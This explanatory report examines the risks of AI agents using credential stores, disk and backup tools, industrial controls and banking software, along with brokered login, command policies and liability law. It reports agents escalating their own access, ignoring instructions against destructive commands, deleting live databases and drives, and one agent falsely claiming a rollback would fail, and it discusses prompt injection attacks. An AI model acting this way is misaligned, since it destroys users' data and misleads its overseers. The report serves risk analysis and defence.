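Blocking the password manager would have done little in any of these cases, because the credentials were elsewhere. Instructing the agent not to seek more access isn't enough either. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's training found that the model escalated its own access in about 0.2% of episodes, and that instructions against this did not always work. It is safer to give the agent only narrow, short-lived credentials and leave no other usable ones within its reach.

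Anthropic also found that the model most often tried to bypass restrictions when it lacked the access its task required or when a fault blocked its work. A ban that leaves an agent without a legitimate way to sign in may therefore make it more likely to seek unauthorized access.

### The argument for a total ban

The case for keeping agents away from credential stores altogether has four premises:

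1. A credential store opens most of the user's accounts at once.
2. An agent that can operate the store might reveal or misuse its contents, because of an attack, a mistake or overeager behaviour.
3. The user could not reliably undo the damage.
4. An agent can't use a credential without seeing it, so it can't benefit from the store without being exposed to its secrets.

The first premise is true of most people who use a password manager, although a user could give the agent a separate store with only a few logins. The second requires only that a failure be possible, and the LayerX tests and the coding assistant's leak show that it is. Better models make such failures rarer, but a single one could still cause a very large loss. The third is partly true. Users can change their passwords, but only after they notice the theft, and they can't take back messages a thief has already read.

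The fourth premise is false. People who use autofill sign in without seeing their passwords, and a browser sends session cookies to websites without showing them to anyone. An agent can also sign in without seeing the password if separate software enters it.

Without that premise, the argument supports a narrower ban. The agent should not operate the password manager's windows or see the secrets inside, but it may ask the password manager to sign it in.

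Claude Code's control tiers have no setting for password managers. View-only access would leave the worst risk in place, because a password leaks as soon as the agent sees it. Click-only access would be worse, because one click can reveal a password. Blocking the application's windows and giving the agent a separate way to request a login would address the risk much better.

### How brokered login works

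A brokered login is a sign-in where separate software enters the credential, so the agent's model never sees it. In Chrome, Google Password Manager does this for Gemini, with the user's permission. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* describes a settings page, "Gemini can sign in for you", which lists the sites where the user has allowed automatic sign-in. Permission for a site seems to last until the user deletes that site from the list.

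The password manager 1Password asks more often. It first offered brokered login for agents in October 2025 with Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for agents to use, according to a press release on Business Wire. In March 2026, 1Password announced that Anthropic would integrate its software and that it was also collaborating with OpenAI. The link to Claude launched on 16 July, when Cohen and Culea (2026), in *1Password for Claude*, described it as "credential access without credential exposure". It works through Claude's Chrome extension and two desktop applications. 1Password sets out the process in detail:

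1. The user pairs the Claude and 1Password desktop applications once. 1Password checks the digital signature on the Claude application to confirm that Anthropic published it.
2. When Claude reaches a login page, it sends 1Password a description of what it wants to do. 1Password uses this only to find matching logins and to show the user the request, so nothing written in the description can release a password.
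3. The user approves the suggested login, picks a different one or refuses, and confirms the choice with a fingerprint or other biometric check.
4. The 1Password application sends the approved login in encrypted form to 1Password's own browser extension, which keeps it in memory and never writes it to disk.
5. Claude stops reading the page. The extension fills in the login, but only if the site matches the address saved with it, and then submits the form.
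6. Claude starts reading again once 1Password reports the result. If the submission failed, 1Password first clears the password from the page.

Claude learns the title, username and website of each login the user approved, and whether the sign-in worked. The biometric check is particularly useful with a computer-use agent, because the agent might otherwise be able to click the approval button itself.

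1Password also has to keep the agent from using its extension directly. When an agent takes over a browser tab, a feature called Agentic Mode hides the extension's buttons and suggestions there. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says Agentic Mode is on by default, even for people who have not connected 1Password to Claude.

Agentic Mode protects the browser extension but not the 1Password desktop application, which an agent with screen control might open if the user allowed it. Users who give Claude screen control would be wise to put that application on their denied list as well. This should not interfere with brokered login, which does not require Claude to click in the application.

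The approval can outlast the task, although Cohen and Culea write in the announcement that access ends when the task does. According to 1Password, the extension discards the login when the agent signals that its task is complete, when the browser closes, or after nine hours at the latest. If the agent never sends that signal, its session could still have access to the login after the task ends.

The integration is in beta, runs only on Macs and requires a paid Claude plan. 1Password says it does not support passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key, and that sites where people sign in through another account, such as Google, may not work properly. Users have to handle those logins themselves. *1Password's new solution mitigates the security risks of AI agent account access* (McNeal, 2026) reported on 22 October that 1Password was extending the integration to Muse and Grok,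 with more agents to follow.

Brokering deals well with secrets on the screen, and checking the website's address protects against fake login pages. Brokering is weaker against planted instructions, because a manipulated agent can still request a login and the user may approve it without reading the prompt. 1Password also acknowledges that malware running with the user's rights could interfere with the process, and that a compromised Claude application could make false requests, though the user would still have to approve them.

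The broker can also have flaws. After the researcher Guy Fischman reported a problem, 1Password published a security advisory about the feature that automatically signs its extension's users in to 1Password.com. Users only had to keep the extension up to date. But a company that brokers logins for many agents is an attractive target, and a serious flaw there could expose far more than one agent's mistake could.

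### What a signed-in agent can do

After a brokered login, the agent can do whatever the account allows. 1Password says that its guarantees do not cover "the agent's behavior once a session exists" and leaves that to the agent's maker.

In one of Cohen and Culea's own examples, the owner of a small business asks Claude for a summary of revenue from Stripe, a payment service. The task requires only reading, but the owner's login normally allows changes too. Hiding the password doesn't limit the damage if Claude misreads the page or follows a planted instruction. Many services also let a signed-in user create access keys or change the recovery address, so an agent could obtain a new, lasting credential without seeing the password.

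Sharma and Grossman describe current systems as all-or-nothing, because an agent that can open a calendar can usually read and change everything in it. If asked to find room for a meeting, it might delete other events. In AC4A, their research system, an application divides its contents into a hierarchy, such as years, months and days. The user then permits specific actions on specific parts of the hierarchy, such as reading January's events.

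Before the agent acts, AC4A determines which permissions the action needs, subtracts those the user has granted, and allows the action only if none remain. If the user has granted permission to read January events, AC4A would block an attempt to read events from 30 January to 2 February, because the two days in February are not covered. It would also block an attempt to delete an event on 15 January, because permission to read does not include permission to change.

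AC4A would solve much of the problem that brokering leaves, but it depends on applications labeling their contents accurately and users choosing the right permissions. It also can't determine whether a permitted action is sensible. Until websites support something like it, a simpler option is to give the agent a separate account with fewer rights, where the service allows that. The business owner could then approve a read-only login for the revenue summary.

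### One-time codes, key files and an untidy password manager

A sensible rule is that an agent should not be able to read a credential or operate software that reveals one, but may have a broker use one on its behalf. This rule is easy to apply to a password manager, but harder for software that holds credentials but has another main purpose.

Email is the most awkward case because a mail program is, in effect, a credential store for every account that relies on it for signing in or resetting a password. Many sites email a one-time code when someone signs in, and that code is a credential even though it expires within minutes. 1Password can fill in one-time codes saved with a login, but this does not stop an agent from reading a code in the inbox. An agent with access to the inbox may also see password reset links.

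A strict ban on agents controlling software that holds credentials would also cover email, since inboxes receive login codes and password resets. That would prevent some of the most useful work an agent can do. The danger is greatest when the agent can both read the inbox and work on websites that accept the emailed codes. A reasonable compromise is to keep those two tasks separate and have the user enter the codes. Users can also switch important accounts to codes generated by a password manager, although this does not help if the site still allows resets by email.

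Programmers often keep the keys to online services in plain text configuration files. Text editors, terminals and file managers all give access to these files, so blocking applications by name does little to protect the keys. Christodorescu and colleagues include leaks of secrets from Devin, an AI coding agent, among their eleven case studies. They classify the leaks as failures of both least privilege and secure information flow, the principle that a system should control where sensitive data can travel.

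Cohen and Culea recommend that software issue each secret only when a task needs it, and only for that task. An agent can then read the configuration file without learning a secret that would give it access to an account.

Finally, a user might ask an agent to tidy the password manager by removing duplicates and replacing weak passwords. Letting the agent look through the application would break the rule, but most of the job doesn't require seeing any passwords. The agent can find likely duplicates from titles, usernames and websites, which 1Password already shows to Claude for approved logins. The password manager can identify weak and reused passwords itself and give the agent only the results.

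Android Authority found a "Change it for me" button in a test version of Google Chrome that has Gemini replace weak and reused passwords on the websites that use them. The feature would satisfy the rule if Chrome's password manager generated and entered the new passwords without showing them to Gemini. Deleting entries needs more care, because an entry that looks like a duplicate may hold the only working password for an account. The agent should propose deletions and leave the user to carry them out.

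## Disk tools, industrial controls and other software that can cause permanent loss

An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects with reasonable effort or expense. Erasing a disk that holds the only copies of ten years of photographs is irreversible, but deleting a saved password usually isn't, because the owner can reset it in a few minutes. Programs that format or partition disks are the obvious example of software that can cause permanent loss, but the agents that have destroyed data so far have mostly done it by other means.

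### Irreversibility, severity and scope

Irreversibility is different from severity, which is how much harm an action does, and from scope, which is how much it affects, from one file to a whole company. Formatting an empty memory stick is irreversible but harmless. Deleting one file is narrow in scope but severe if the file is the only copy of a thesis. Taking a shop's website offline affects the whole business, but the owner can switch it back on.

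If an action is reversible, the user can let the agent go ahead and correct any mistakes afterwards, but a safeguard against an irreversible action has to work before the agent acts. The severity and scope of the possible harm then determine how much inconvenience the safeguard is worth.

Whether an action is reversible depends on more than the application. A file deleted in the Mac's Finder normally goes to the trash, where the user can retrieve it until someone empties the trash. A disk tool that can erase a drive can also just report how much space is left. Even recovering from an erased drive may take only an afternoon if the owner has a complete, recent backup.

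Backups can make a deletion reversible, but only if the agent can't destroy them along with the original. A delay between the command and the erasure can also help if someone notices the mistake in time. If an agent changes a few figures in a spreadsheet, the owner may not notice until every backup contains the error.

Backup software belongs on a user's list of denied applications at least as much as disk tools do, because an agent that can delete backups can make any later mistake permanent.

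### An expected-loss calculation

A simple calculation shows how much a backup can change the decision. All the figures here are illustrative.

Suppose a user wants an agent to clear space on a full disk. The task is worth £10 to the user, and there is a 1 in 2,000 chance that the agent will erase the whole disk. If losing the disk's contents would cost the user £30,000, the expected cost is £30,000 ÷ 2,000, or £15. This is more than the task is worth, so the user should not give the agent the task.

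Now suppose the user has a backup, which cuts the loss to £500 for the time spent restoring the disk and the work lost since the last copy. The agent, the application and the chance of a mistake are the same, but the expected cost falls to 25p, so the user can reasonably allow the task.

Even a backup that fails one time in ten reduces the average loss from an erased disk to £3,450 and the expected cost to about £1.73, well below £10. But if the backup is on the same disk, the agent erases both and the expected cost returns to £15.

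An expected cost is an average, so it can understate the danger to someone who couldn't survive the loss. A small firm that would go bankrupt if it lost £30,000 should require a lower chance of loss than a large firm. The risk also grows with repetition. If the small firm ran 1,000 such tasks, it would have about a 39% chance of losing at least one disk.

### Unknown probabilities and attackers

In practice, nobody knows the probability. News reports show that agents sometimes erase drives, but not how many similar tasks went well.

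The user can still work out the highest acceptable probability by dividing the value of the task by the possible loss. Without a backup, the £10 task is worth the risk only if the chance of erasing the disk is below 1 in 3,000. A backup raises that limit to 1 in 50.

The backup also makes it much easier to test whether the agent is safe enough. A common statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A company would need about 150 such trials to show that the rate is below 1 in 50, and could run them on a spare machine. It would need about 9,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 3,000, and might have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

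Even 9,000 successful trials on ordinary tasks provide little evidence about how often the agent would fail under attack, because an attacker looks for the conditions in which it fails. Suppose an attacker plants instructions in a file on the disk, and such an attack works one time in ten. When the agent encounters the attack during a task, the expected cost is £3,000 without a backup and £50 with one, both too much for a task worth £10.

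Most tasks won't involve an attack. If one in 1,000 does, attacks add £3 to the average cost of a task without a backup and 5p with one. But attackers can change that frequency too, for example by planting instructions more widely once many people use agents for the same job.

When an agent reads material from strangers, it is therefore safer to limit the possible loss than to rely on an estimate of its probability. With a backup that the agent can't reach, the user in this example loses at most £500, however good the attack is.

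### Deletions by agents in 2025 and 2026

Most of the documented cases involve coding agents, which issue commands instead of clicking. These cases show what can happen when an agent has access to important data, but not how often a computer-use agent would make the same mistake.

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company SaaStr. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry, the agent did this during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the software, and after repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent was able to alter the live database while it was doing development work.

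The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, wouldn't work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data (Fortune, 2025). If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on recoverable data. Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan.

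Google's coding tool Antigravity wiped a user's drive in late 2025. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) identifies the user as Tassos M, a photographer in Greece who was building a program to sort his pictures. He had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking. The agent tried to clear the project's temporary files but ran the command on his whole D: drive. The deletion bypassed the Recycle Bin and Tassos couldn't recover the files, though he had copies of most of them on another drive.

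Tassos accepted part of the blame for using Turbo mode. With approvals on, he would have had a chance to stop the command, but he is not a developer and might not have noticed that it targeted the wrong location. Another user reports in an unconfirmed post on Google's forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity wiped a C: drive in July 2026.

The best-documented case of 2026 is that of PocketOS, which handles reservations and payments for car rental firms. In April, its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) reports that the agent ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It guessed that the volume belonged only to the test system, but the live database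 was on it.

The agent could do this because it found a Railway access token on the user's computer. Abdelwahab gives Railway's description of the incident in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway offered tokens limited to a single project, but this one covered the whole account. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent also had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless asked.

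The deletion took nine seconds. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the backups were on the same volume as the live data, and that one request deleted both without any confirmation. Crane spent two days trying to reconstruct the records from a three-month-old backup and recent transaction statements, while his customers did emergency work by hand. Only Railway could reverse the loss, and it then restored the data, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware.

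A delay would have prevented most of that. Customers who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo it, but the API, which other programs use to send Railway requests, erased volumes immediately. A computer-use agent that clicked the delete button on the website would have done less damage than this agent did by sending a request to the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and delayed the deletion of backups too. Abdelwahab describes the approach as making destructive actions slow and recoverable ones fast.

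In another 2026 case, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages in November, and it deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law notes. He later recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, attributes the recovery to Dropbox's version history, which Claude could not access.

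A block on disk tools would not have prevented any of these four losses. Replit's agent used its access to the database, Antigravity ran a command to clear a folder, and Cursor's agent sent a request to a cloud provider. Claude needed access to Baude's documents to do what he had asked.

Blocking disk tools can still be useful. Coding agents have little reason to open a disk tool's window, so their accidents are weak evidence of what would happen if a computer-use agent opened one. The block also inconveniences few users, since few people need an agent to reformat their drives. But an agent that also has access to a file manager, a database program or a cloud provider's website could still cause permanent loss.

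Watching the agent is not much protection either, because these deletions happen too fast. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a September 2026 incident in which Claude Code allegedly deleted more than 450 files a second. Cross reports that the user had told it to change only a test copy. The copy contained a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder lead to another, and the deletion spread through it to the real files.

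Where the data survived, it was in a copy that the agent had not destroyed: Replit's rollback, Tassos's second drive, Railway's recovery or Dropbox's old versions. The outcome can be much worse without one. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work. The show can't air, which suggests that its makers had no usable backup.

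### A command policy with three levels

Rules about individual commands can be more precise than rules about whole applications. *VIGIL* (Ahuja, Kordjazi and colleagues, 2026) describes an IT support agent that Amazon tested for ten weeks on 100 company computers. When a user reports a problem, the agent examines the computer, looks up similar cases and tries to fix the fault. A separate program on the same computer checks the agent's commands against written rules and assigns each one to a level.

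| Level | What happens | Published examples |
| :- | :- | :- |
| **Allow** | The command runs immediately | Listing the running programs; showing details of the system |
| **Warn** | The agent explains the purpose and effect, and the user decides | Closing Chrome; installing 7-Zip, a program for compressing files |
| **Deny** | The command never runs | Formatting the C: drive; creating a user account; deleting firewall rules |

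Some of these choices depend on whether the action can be undone. Formatting the system drive destroys the operating system, the programs and the user's files, so the policy forbids it outright. The user can uninstall 7-Zip, so the agent only needs to ask before installing it. Closing Chrome could permanently lose unsaved work, but usually not much, and the user is in a good position to judge.

The other refusals are for security reasons. An administrator can easily delete an unwanted account or restore a firewall rule, but in the meantime an intruder could use the account to get back in, or reach the computer through the gap in the firewall. Installing software also deserves more caution than the 7-Zip example suggests, because uninstalling an unknown program doesn't undo what it did while running.

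The rules are deterministic and the model can't override them, which is a clear advantage over the written instructions that Cursor's agent ignored. The agent also checks the computer after each step of a repair and chooses reversible steps where it can.

However, the trial is weak evidence that the policy prevents harm. Ahuja and colleagues measured things like speed and user satisfaction, but they don't report how often the policy stopped a dangerous command, missed one or blocked a harmless one. The restrictions also prevented some useful work. In one session the agent couldn't restart the computer's audio service because it lacked administrator rights, and several users asked for it to have more permissions.

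The rules also have to cover every command that has the same effect as a banned one. A ban on formatting would not have saved Tassos's drive, because Antigravity emptied it with a command meant to delete a folder. A better rule would block any command that erases a whole drive.

A computer-use agent's clicks are harder to check than written commands, but control tiers, which limit what the agent can do in each program, are a rough substitute for checking each action. The agent's software could block backup programs, ask the user before opening an installer, and make disk tools view-only, so that the agent could report which drive was full but not erase it.

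The ban on permanent deletions in Anthropic's Chrome extension is closer to a "deny" level. A similar rule for the whole desktop would cover file managers as well as disk tools, if the software could detect which clicks delete things permanently.

### Industrial control systems

Backups are much less useful when software controls physical equipment. Operational technology means computer systems that monitor or operate such equipment, including industrial controls, building management and fire control systems. If an agent releases untreated water from a treatment works, the operators can restore the software's settings from a backup, but they can't recover the water.

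A computer-use agent could do this through a human-machine interface, the screen from which operators supervise and run a plant. The interface may look to the agent like any other application with buttons and numbers.

The main official guidance is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US agency responsible for critical infrastructure security, wrote it with eight other agencies. The nine agencies come from seven countries, including Australia, Germany and the UK. The guidance is voluntary and covers AI agents as well as simpler systems.

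The agencies write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. One reason is that a model may invent plausible but false information, which could lead operators to damage equipment or create unsafe conditions. Models may also respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements, and their reasoning is hard to audit after an accident.

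Industrial plants can still use some AI. Some modern controllers run small predictive models for jobs such as balancing loads. CISA notes that companies typically use language models in their business networks, further from the equipment, sometimes with data exported from the plant. For AI that actively controls equipment, the guidance recommends limiting what it can do without a person involved.

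Human approval has weaknesses. CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them, that false alarms add to operators' workload, and that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the plant manually. It therefore recommends other protections, such as safety thresholds and independent sensors that prompt a person to step in. Operators should also be able to switch back to conventional automation or manual control if the AI fails. A stop button may not be enough, because stopping a process halfway can be dangerous.

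CISA's most useful recommendation for computer-use agents is to prefer network designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no permanent connection back in. An agent could then use a copy of the data to summarise pump readings or suggest when to service a generator, and an engineer would decide what to do.

Giving the agent an exported copy of the readings is safer than giving it view-only access to the operators' screen. With view-only access, the agent runs on a computer that can control the plant, and safety depends on the vendor's software blocking every click. An exported copy has no controls to click, and it also limits what an attacker can gain through prompt injection, which CISA lists as a risk. A manipulated agent could still give the engineer bad advice.

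The expected-loss calculation supports such a strict rule. In the disk example, a backup cut the loss from £30,000 to £500, so the user could tolerate a fairly high chance of a mistake. No backup can reduce the harm from an injury or a flood in this way. The chance of an accident would have to be extremely low, and no plant could run enough trials to show that it was. A plant's owner should therefore keep general-purpose computer-use agents off any machine that can operate the equipment.

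Smart thermostats, locks and alarms raise the same problem on a smaller scale because they also have physical effects, although CISA did not write its guidance for homes. If an agent sets the living room three degrees too warm, the owner can quickly correct it, but an agent that unlocks the front door while the family is away may let in a burglar. A user could therefore sensibly let an agent control the thermostat but not the lock.

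## Banking, payment and other software that commits the user

A committing act binds the user to other people, as a payment, a trade, a contract or a message sent in the user's name does. If an agent orders the wrong sofa, the shop has the user's money and an order it is entitled to rely on, even though nothing has been destroyed and the shop may well give a refund. Banking and payment software exists to perform committing acts, and in October 2026 several of the largest US banks began blocking customers' AI agents from using it.

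### Commitments and permanent losses

Whether an action commits the user is separate from whether it can be reversed. A card payment binds the user even though the card company can later return the money, while erasing a photograph is irreversible but creates no obligation to anyone. Some actions are both binding and hard to reverse. Money transferred to a fraudster is hard to recover, and an investor who sells shares by mistake may have to pay more to buy them back.

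A user with a backup can undo a deletion without anyone else's help, but undoing a commitment takes either the other party's consent or a legal right to withdraw. By then the other party may also have acted on the commitment, as when a landlord who has accepted a tenant turns other applicants away. In a dispute, both sides may agree about what the agent did but not about whether the user authorised it, so the user needs clear evidence of what they authorised beforehand.

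A contract can bind a user even if software agreed to it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that 49 US states have adopted, "electronic agents" can form a contract without a person reviewing the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also accepts such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The drafters had in mind automated ordering systems, which do only what they are programmed to do. Attribution is harder to decide when an AI agent misreads its instructions.

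Messages are the hardest to classify. Most create no legal duty, but the recipient takes them as the user's word, and a user can accept a job or resign from one by email. An agent can safely draft such an email because the draft has no effect until someone sends it.

### What the banks blocked

The banks began restricting AI agents soon after Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America indicated in a CNBC interview on 14 October that it was limiting agents' access. JPMorgan announced a block when it discussed its third-quarter results, and Citi followed. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that the broker Charles Schwab took the same position within the week. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that Morgan Stanley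 had also begun blocking agents.

| Bank | What it does not allow | What it still allows | Reported by |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| **JPMorgan** | Outside agents operating in its systems, until its own protective tools are ready | Authorised connections that read balances | Albu, PYMNTS |
| **Bank of America** | Unrestricted access to consumer deposits, while it works out who is liable for agents' payments | Authorised connections that read balances | Albu, PYMNTS |
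| **Citi** | Third-party agents logging in to accounts or making transactions on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through certain data-sharing services | Albu |
| **Morgan Stanley** | Third-party agents on its platforms | Not reported | Mills |
| **Schwab** | Outside agents moving customers' money; it blocks Muse dozens of times a week | Authorised connections that read balances | PYMNTS |

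These policies differ from the view-only tier that Anthropic applies to trading platforms. The banks let outside software read balances through a separate data connection, which the customer authorizes with the bank. Citi's rule bars an agent from logging in, so a computer-use agent that logged in to Citi's website just to read a balance would break the rule.

The banks may struggle to enforce this. Mills reports that they find it hard to distinguish an unauthorised bot from a human. A computer-use agent is especially hard to distinguish because it can work on the customer's own computer, in a browser where the customer has already signed in.

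### What agents had been found doing

In most of the incidents that Mills's unnamed sources described, a customer gave an agent permission and a login, and the agent used the account. This breaks most banks' guidelines, which require people to log in to their accounts themselves. In other incidents, agents contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the customer's instructions.

The evidence that agents have acted independently of customers is weak. One bank executive told Mills that it was hard to tell whether a customer had authorised an agent or the agent had "gone rogue". An agent that moves money at 3 a.m. may be following a standing instruction that the bank has never seen. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, and Mills doesn't describe any customer losing money. *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses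 to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) notes that nobody has verified the report's most alarming claims.

The word "unauthorised" causes some of the confusion because it can mean that the bank has not allowed the agent or that the customer has not. In most reported cases, the customer had allowed the agent but the bank had not. These cases show that customers want to delegate and that banks object, but they provide little evidence about how often agents disobey their users.

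### Passwords and responsibility

In late October, Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to share usernames and passwords with outside services, including AI agents. The bank warned that if they did, "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access" (Keverenge, 2026, *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords*). A spokesperson for Chase, JPMorgan's consumer bank, told Mills that customers should not give their login to anyone.

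Bank of America's *Third Party App/Service Data Sharing*, a help page that also covers budgeting apps, explains the risks of sharing a login. A service with the customer's login can see everything the customer can. It may keep the password, lose it in a breach, or go on using it after the customer stops using the service. The safest way to end that access is to change the password.

Alternatively, the customer can log in at the bank and consent to share particular data. The customer can revoke this consent at any time, and it expires after 365 days under Bank of America's *Full Terms* for connections through the data company Plaid. The bank also reserves the right to cut off the third party without notice.

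Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) announces a contract clause on third-party AI tools, effective 24 November, and presents it as a clarification. According to Beliūnas, the clause in effect treats an agent's actions as the customer's own.

Brokered login would prevent the agent from keeping or leaking the password, but it would not satisfy a bank that objects to the agent being in the account.

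### Who bears the loss in the United States

A bank's email can't override federal law, and Keverenge notes that the law still protects customers against unauthorised transfers. But it is hard to determine which transfers count as unauthorised.

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, sets the main rules for consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500, and a consumer can lose more by failing to report a transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that shows it.

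The regulation makes an exception for anyone to whom the consumer has given the means of access, which can include a password. Under its official commentary, if a family member or co-worker with that access goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until the consumer tells the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised.

Suppose a customer gives an agent a bank password to pay a $90 electricity bill, and the agent sends $900. If the law treats the agent like a co-worker who was given the password, the customer bears the whole loss, and telling the bank affects only later transfers. The comparison is imperfect because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. A court could treat the agent's maker as the person who received the password, or treat the agent as the customer's tool, in which case the customer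 initiated the transfer. The customer would probably lose either way.

Prompt injection is a harder case. The commentary protects consumers when a thief obtains the means of access through fraud or robbery, but an attacker who plants instructions for an agent may never obtain the password. The attacker instead misdirects software that the customer willingly gave the password to. The customer can argue that the attacker initiated the transfer, while the bank can answer that it came from a party the customer had given access to. Brokered login is also uncertain, because the customer may not have "furnished" a password that the agent never received.

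The Electronic Fund Transfer Act also bars a bank from using its contract to take away rights the Act gives customers. Wells Fargo's clause therefore can't make customers pay for transfers that the law counts as unauthorised. The clause matters most where the law is unclear or already puts the loss on the customer. A year earlier, *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025), by the research group FinRegLab, warned that the outcome of payment disputes might vary with the circumstances, raising the risk that consumers would bear losses.

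Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use that the cardholder has allowed is not unauthorised, so this limit may not apply if an agent buys the wrong thing. But cardholders can dispute charges for goods that never arrive. A credit card is usually safer than a bank transfer for an agent's purchases.

### Who bears the loss in Europe

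Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, adopted in 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. If the customer denies authorising a payment, the bank's record that someone used the customer's login does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised it. The bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. A bank could argue that giving a password to an unapproved agent was grossly negligent.

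The directive also gives customers with online accounts the right to use a licensed payment initiation service, a company that places payment orders with the bank for them. The bank can't require its own contract with that company, and may refuse it access only for justified reasons connected with fraud or lack of authorisation. If a payment goes wrong, the bank refunds the customer first and then recovers the money from the company if the company was at fault. An AI agent could work through such a service, but an agent that simply logs in and clicks doesn't have the service's legal status.

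For most online payments, the customer must also approve the specific amount and payee, typically in a banking app. If either changes, the approval is no longer valid, so an agent that changed a €90 payment to €900 would need a second approval. Exceptions include some small payments and payments to payees the customer has marked as trusted. The protection also depends on keeping the agent off the device the customer uses to approve payments.

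### The case for a ban, and the replies

Banks' most immediate worry is fraud. Panellists at a conference covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* said that banks had built their defences for humans, not for agents that use a customer's own credentials. A login at an unusual speed or hour may suggest a thief, but it will be much weaker evidence if millions of honest customers use agents. American Banker also cites the $12.5 billion in fraud losses that US consumers reported in 2024, which covers all kinds of fraud and doesn't show how much agents would add.

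A ban could make this problem worse, because blocking every agent that identifies itself gives an advantage to those that pass for the customer, which are harder to monitor. Fraud is therefore a stronger reason for a system of identification than for a permanent ban.

A more specific objection is that authorisation can be unclear, because the bank sees a payment order but not the conversation that led to it. *美银、花旗出手，限制AI Agent* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports that Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, thinks a person should authorise a payment before the money leaves the account. He doesn't want customers complaining that an agent moved their money and that they don't know why or where it went. This is a good reason to require approval for each payment, as European law usually does, but not to stop an agent from preparing the payment.

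The banks also object that nobody has settled who pays for an agent's mistakes. Bank of America is drafting liability rules with agent developers. Albu reports that regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions and think the law may need clarifying. Because liability is still being worked out, this objection supports a temporary block, which is how JPMorgan and Bank of America describe theirs.

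Customers can already delegate their banking to people. Bank of America's *Online Banking Service Agreement* covers representatives with online access on another person's behalf, and Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) covers customers who authorise a person to use the service for them. US law also gives consumers, defined to include their agents and representatives, a right to their financial data. But that right covers only information, and human representatives are people whom the bank can identify and a court can hold responsible. The comparison supports letting customers appoint a registered agent with limited powers, but not letting them give their password to any software they like.

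Accessibility is a harder objection for the banks to answer. Someone who can't use a mouse or follow a complicated website may need help with the payment itself, so read-only access is not enough. The reported restrictions make no exception for them. A customer who gives a relative the password instead takes on the same legal risk, and the relative may be less careful than the software. FinRegLab expects agents to help households manage their daily finances, which would matter most to people who find this difficult now.

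Critics also suspect the banks of protecting their profits. US checking accounts pay an average of 0.1% interest, according to a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, while an agent could move idle cash into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. That would raise the annual interest on $10,000 from $10 to between $330 and $500. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, close to half of the three banks' combined earnings.

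The banks are also building competing products. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is developing Smart Cash, a service to move customers' idle money, and that Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley. A consultant quoted in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* warns that customers may start opening their AI agent instead of their bank's app.

JPMorgan has had a similar dispute before, with companies that collect account data for other apps. In a July 2025 memo, one of the bank's employees complained that these companies were "massively taxing our systems", according to Advisor Perspectives' *In JPMorgan's Data Deal With Plaid, the Giants Cement Their Position* (2025). The bank then reached a deal with one of them, Plaid. Beliūnas expects the same pattern with agents and says the banks are already negotiating to sell access.

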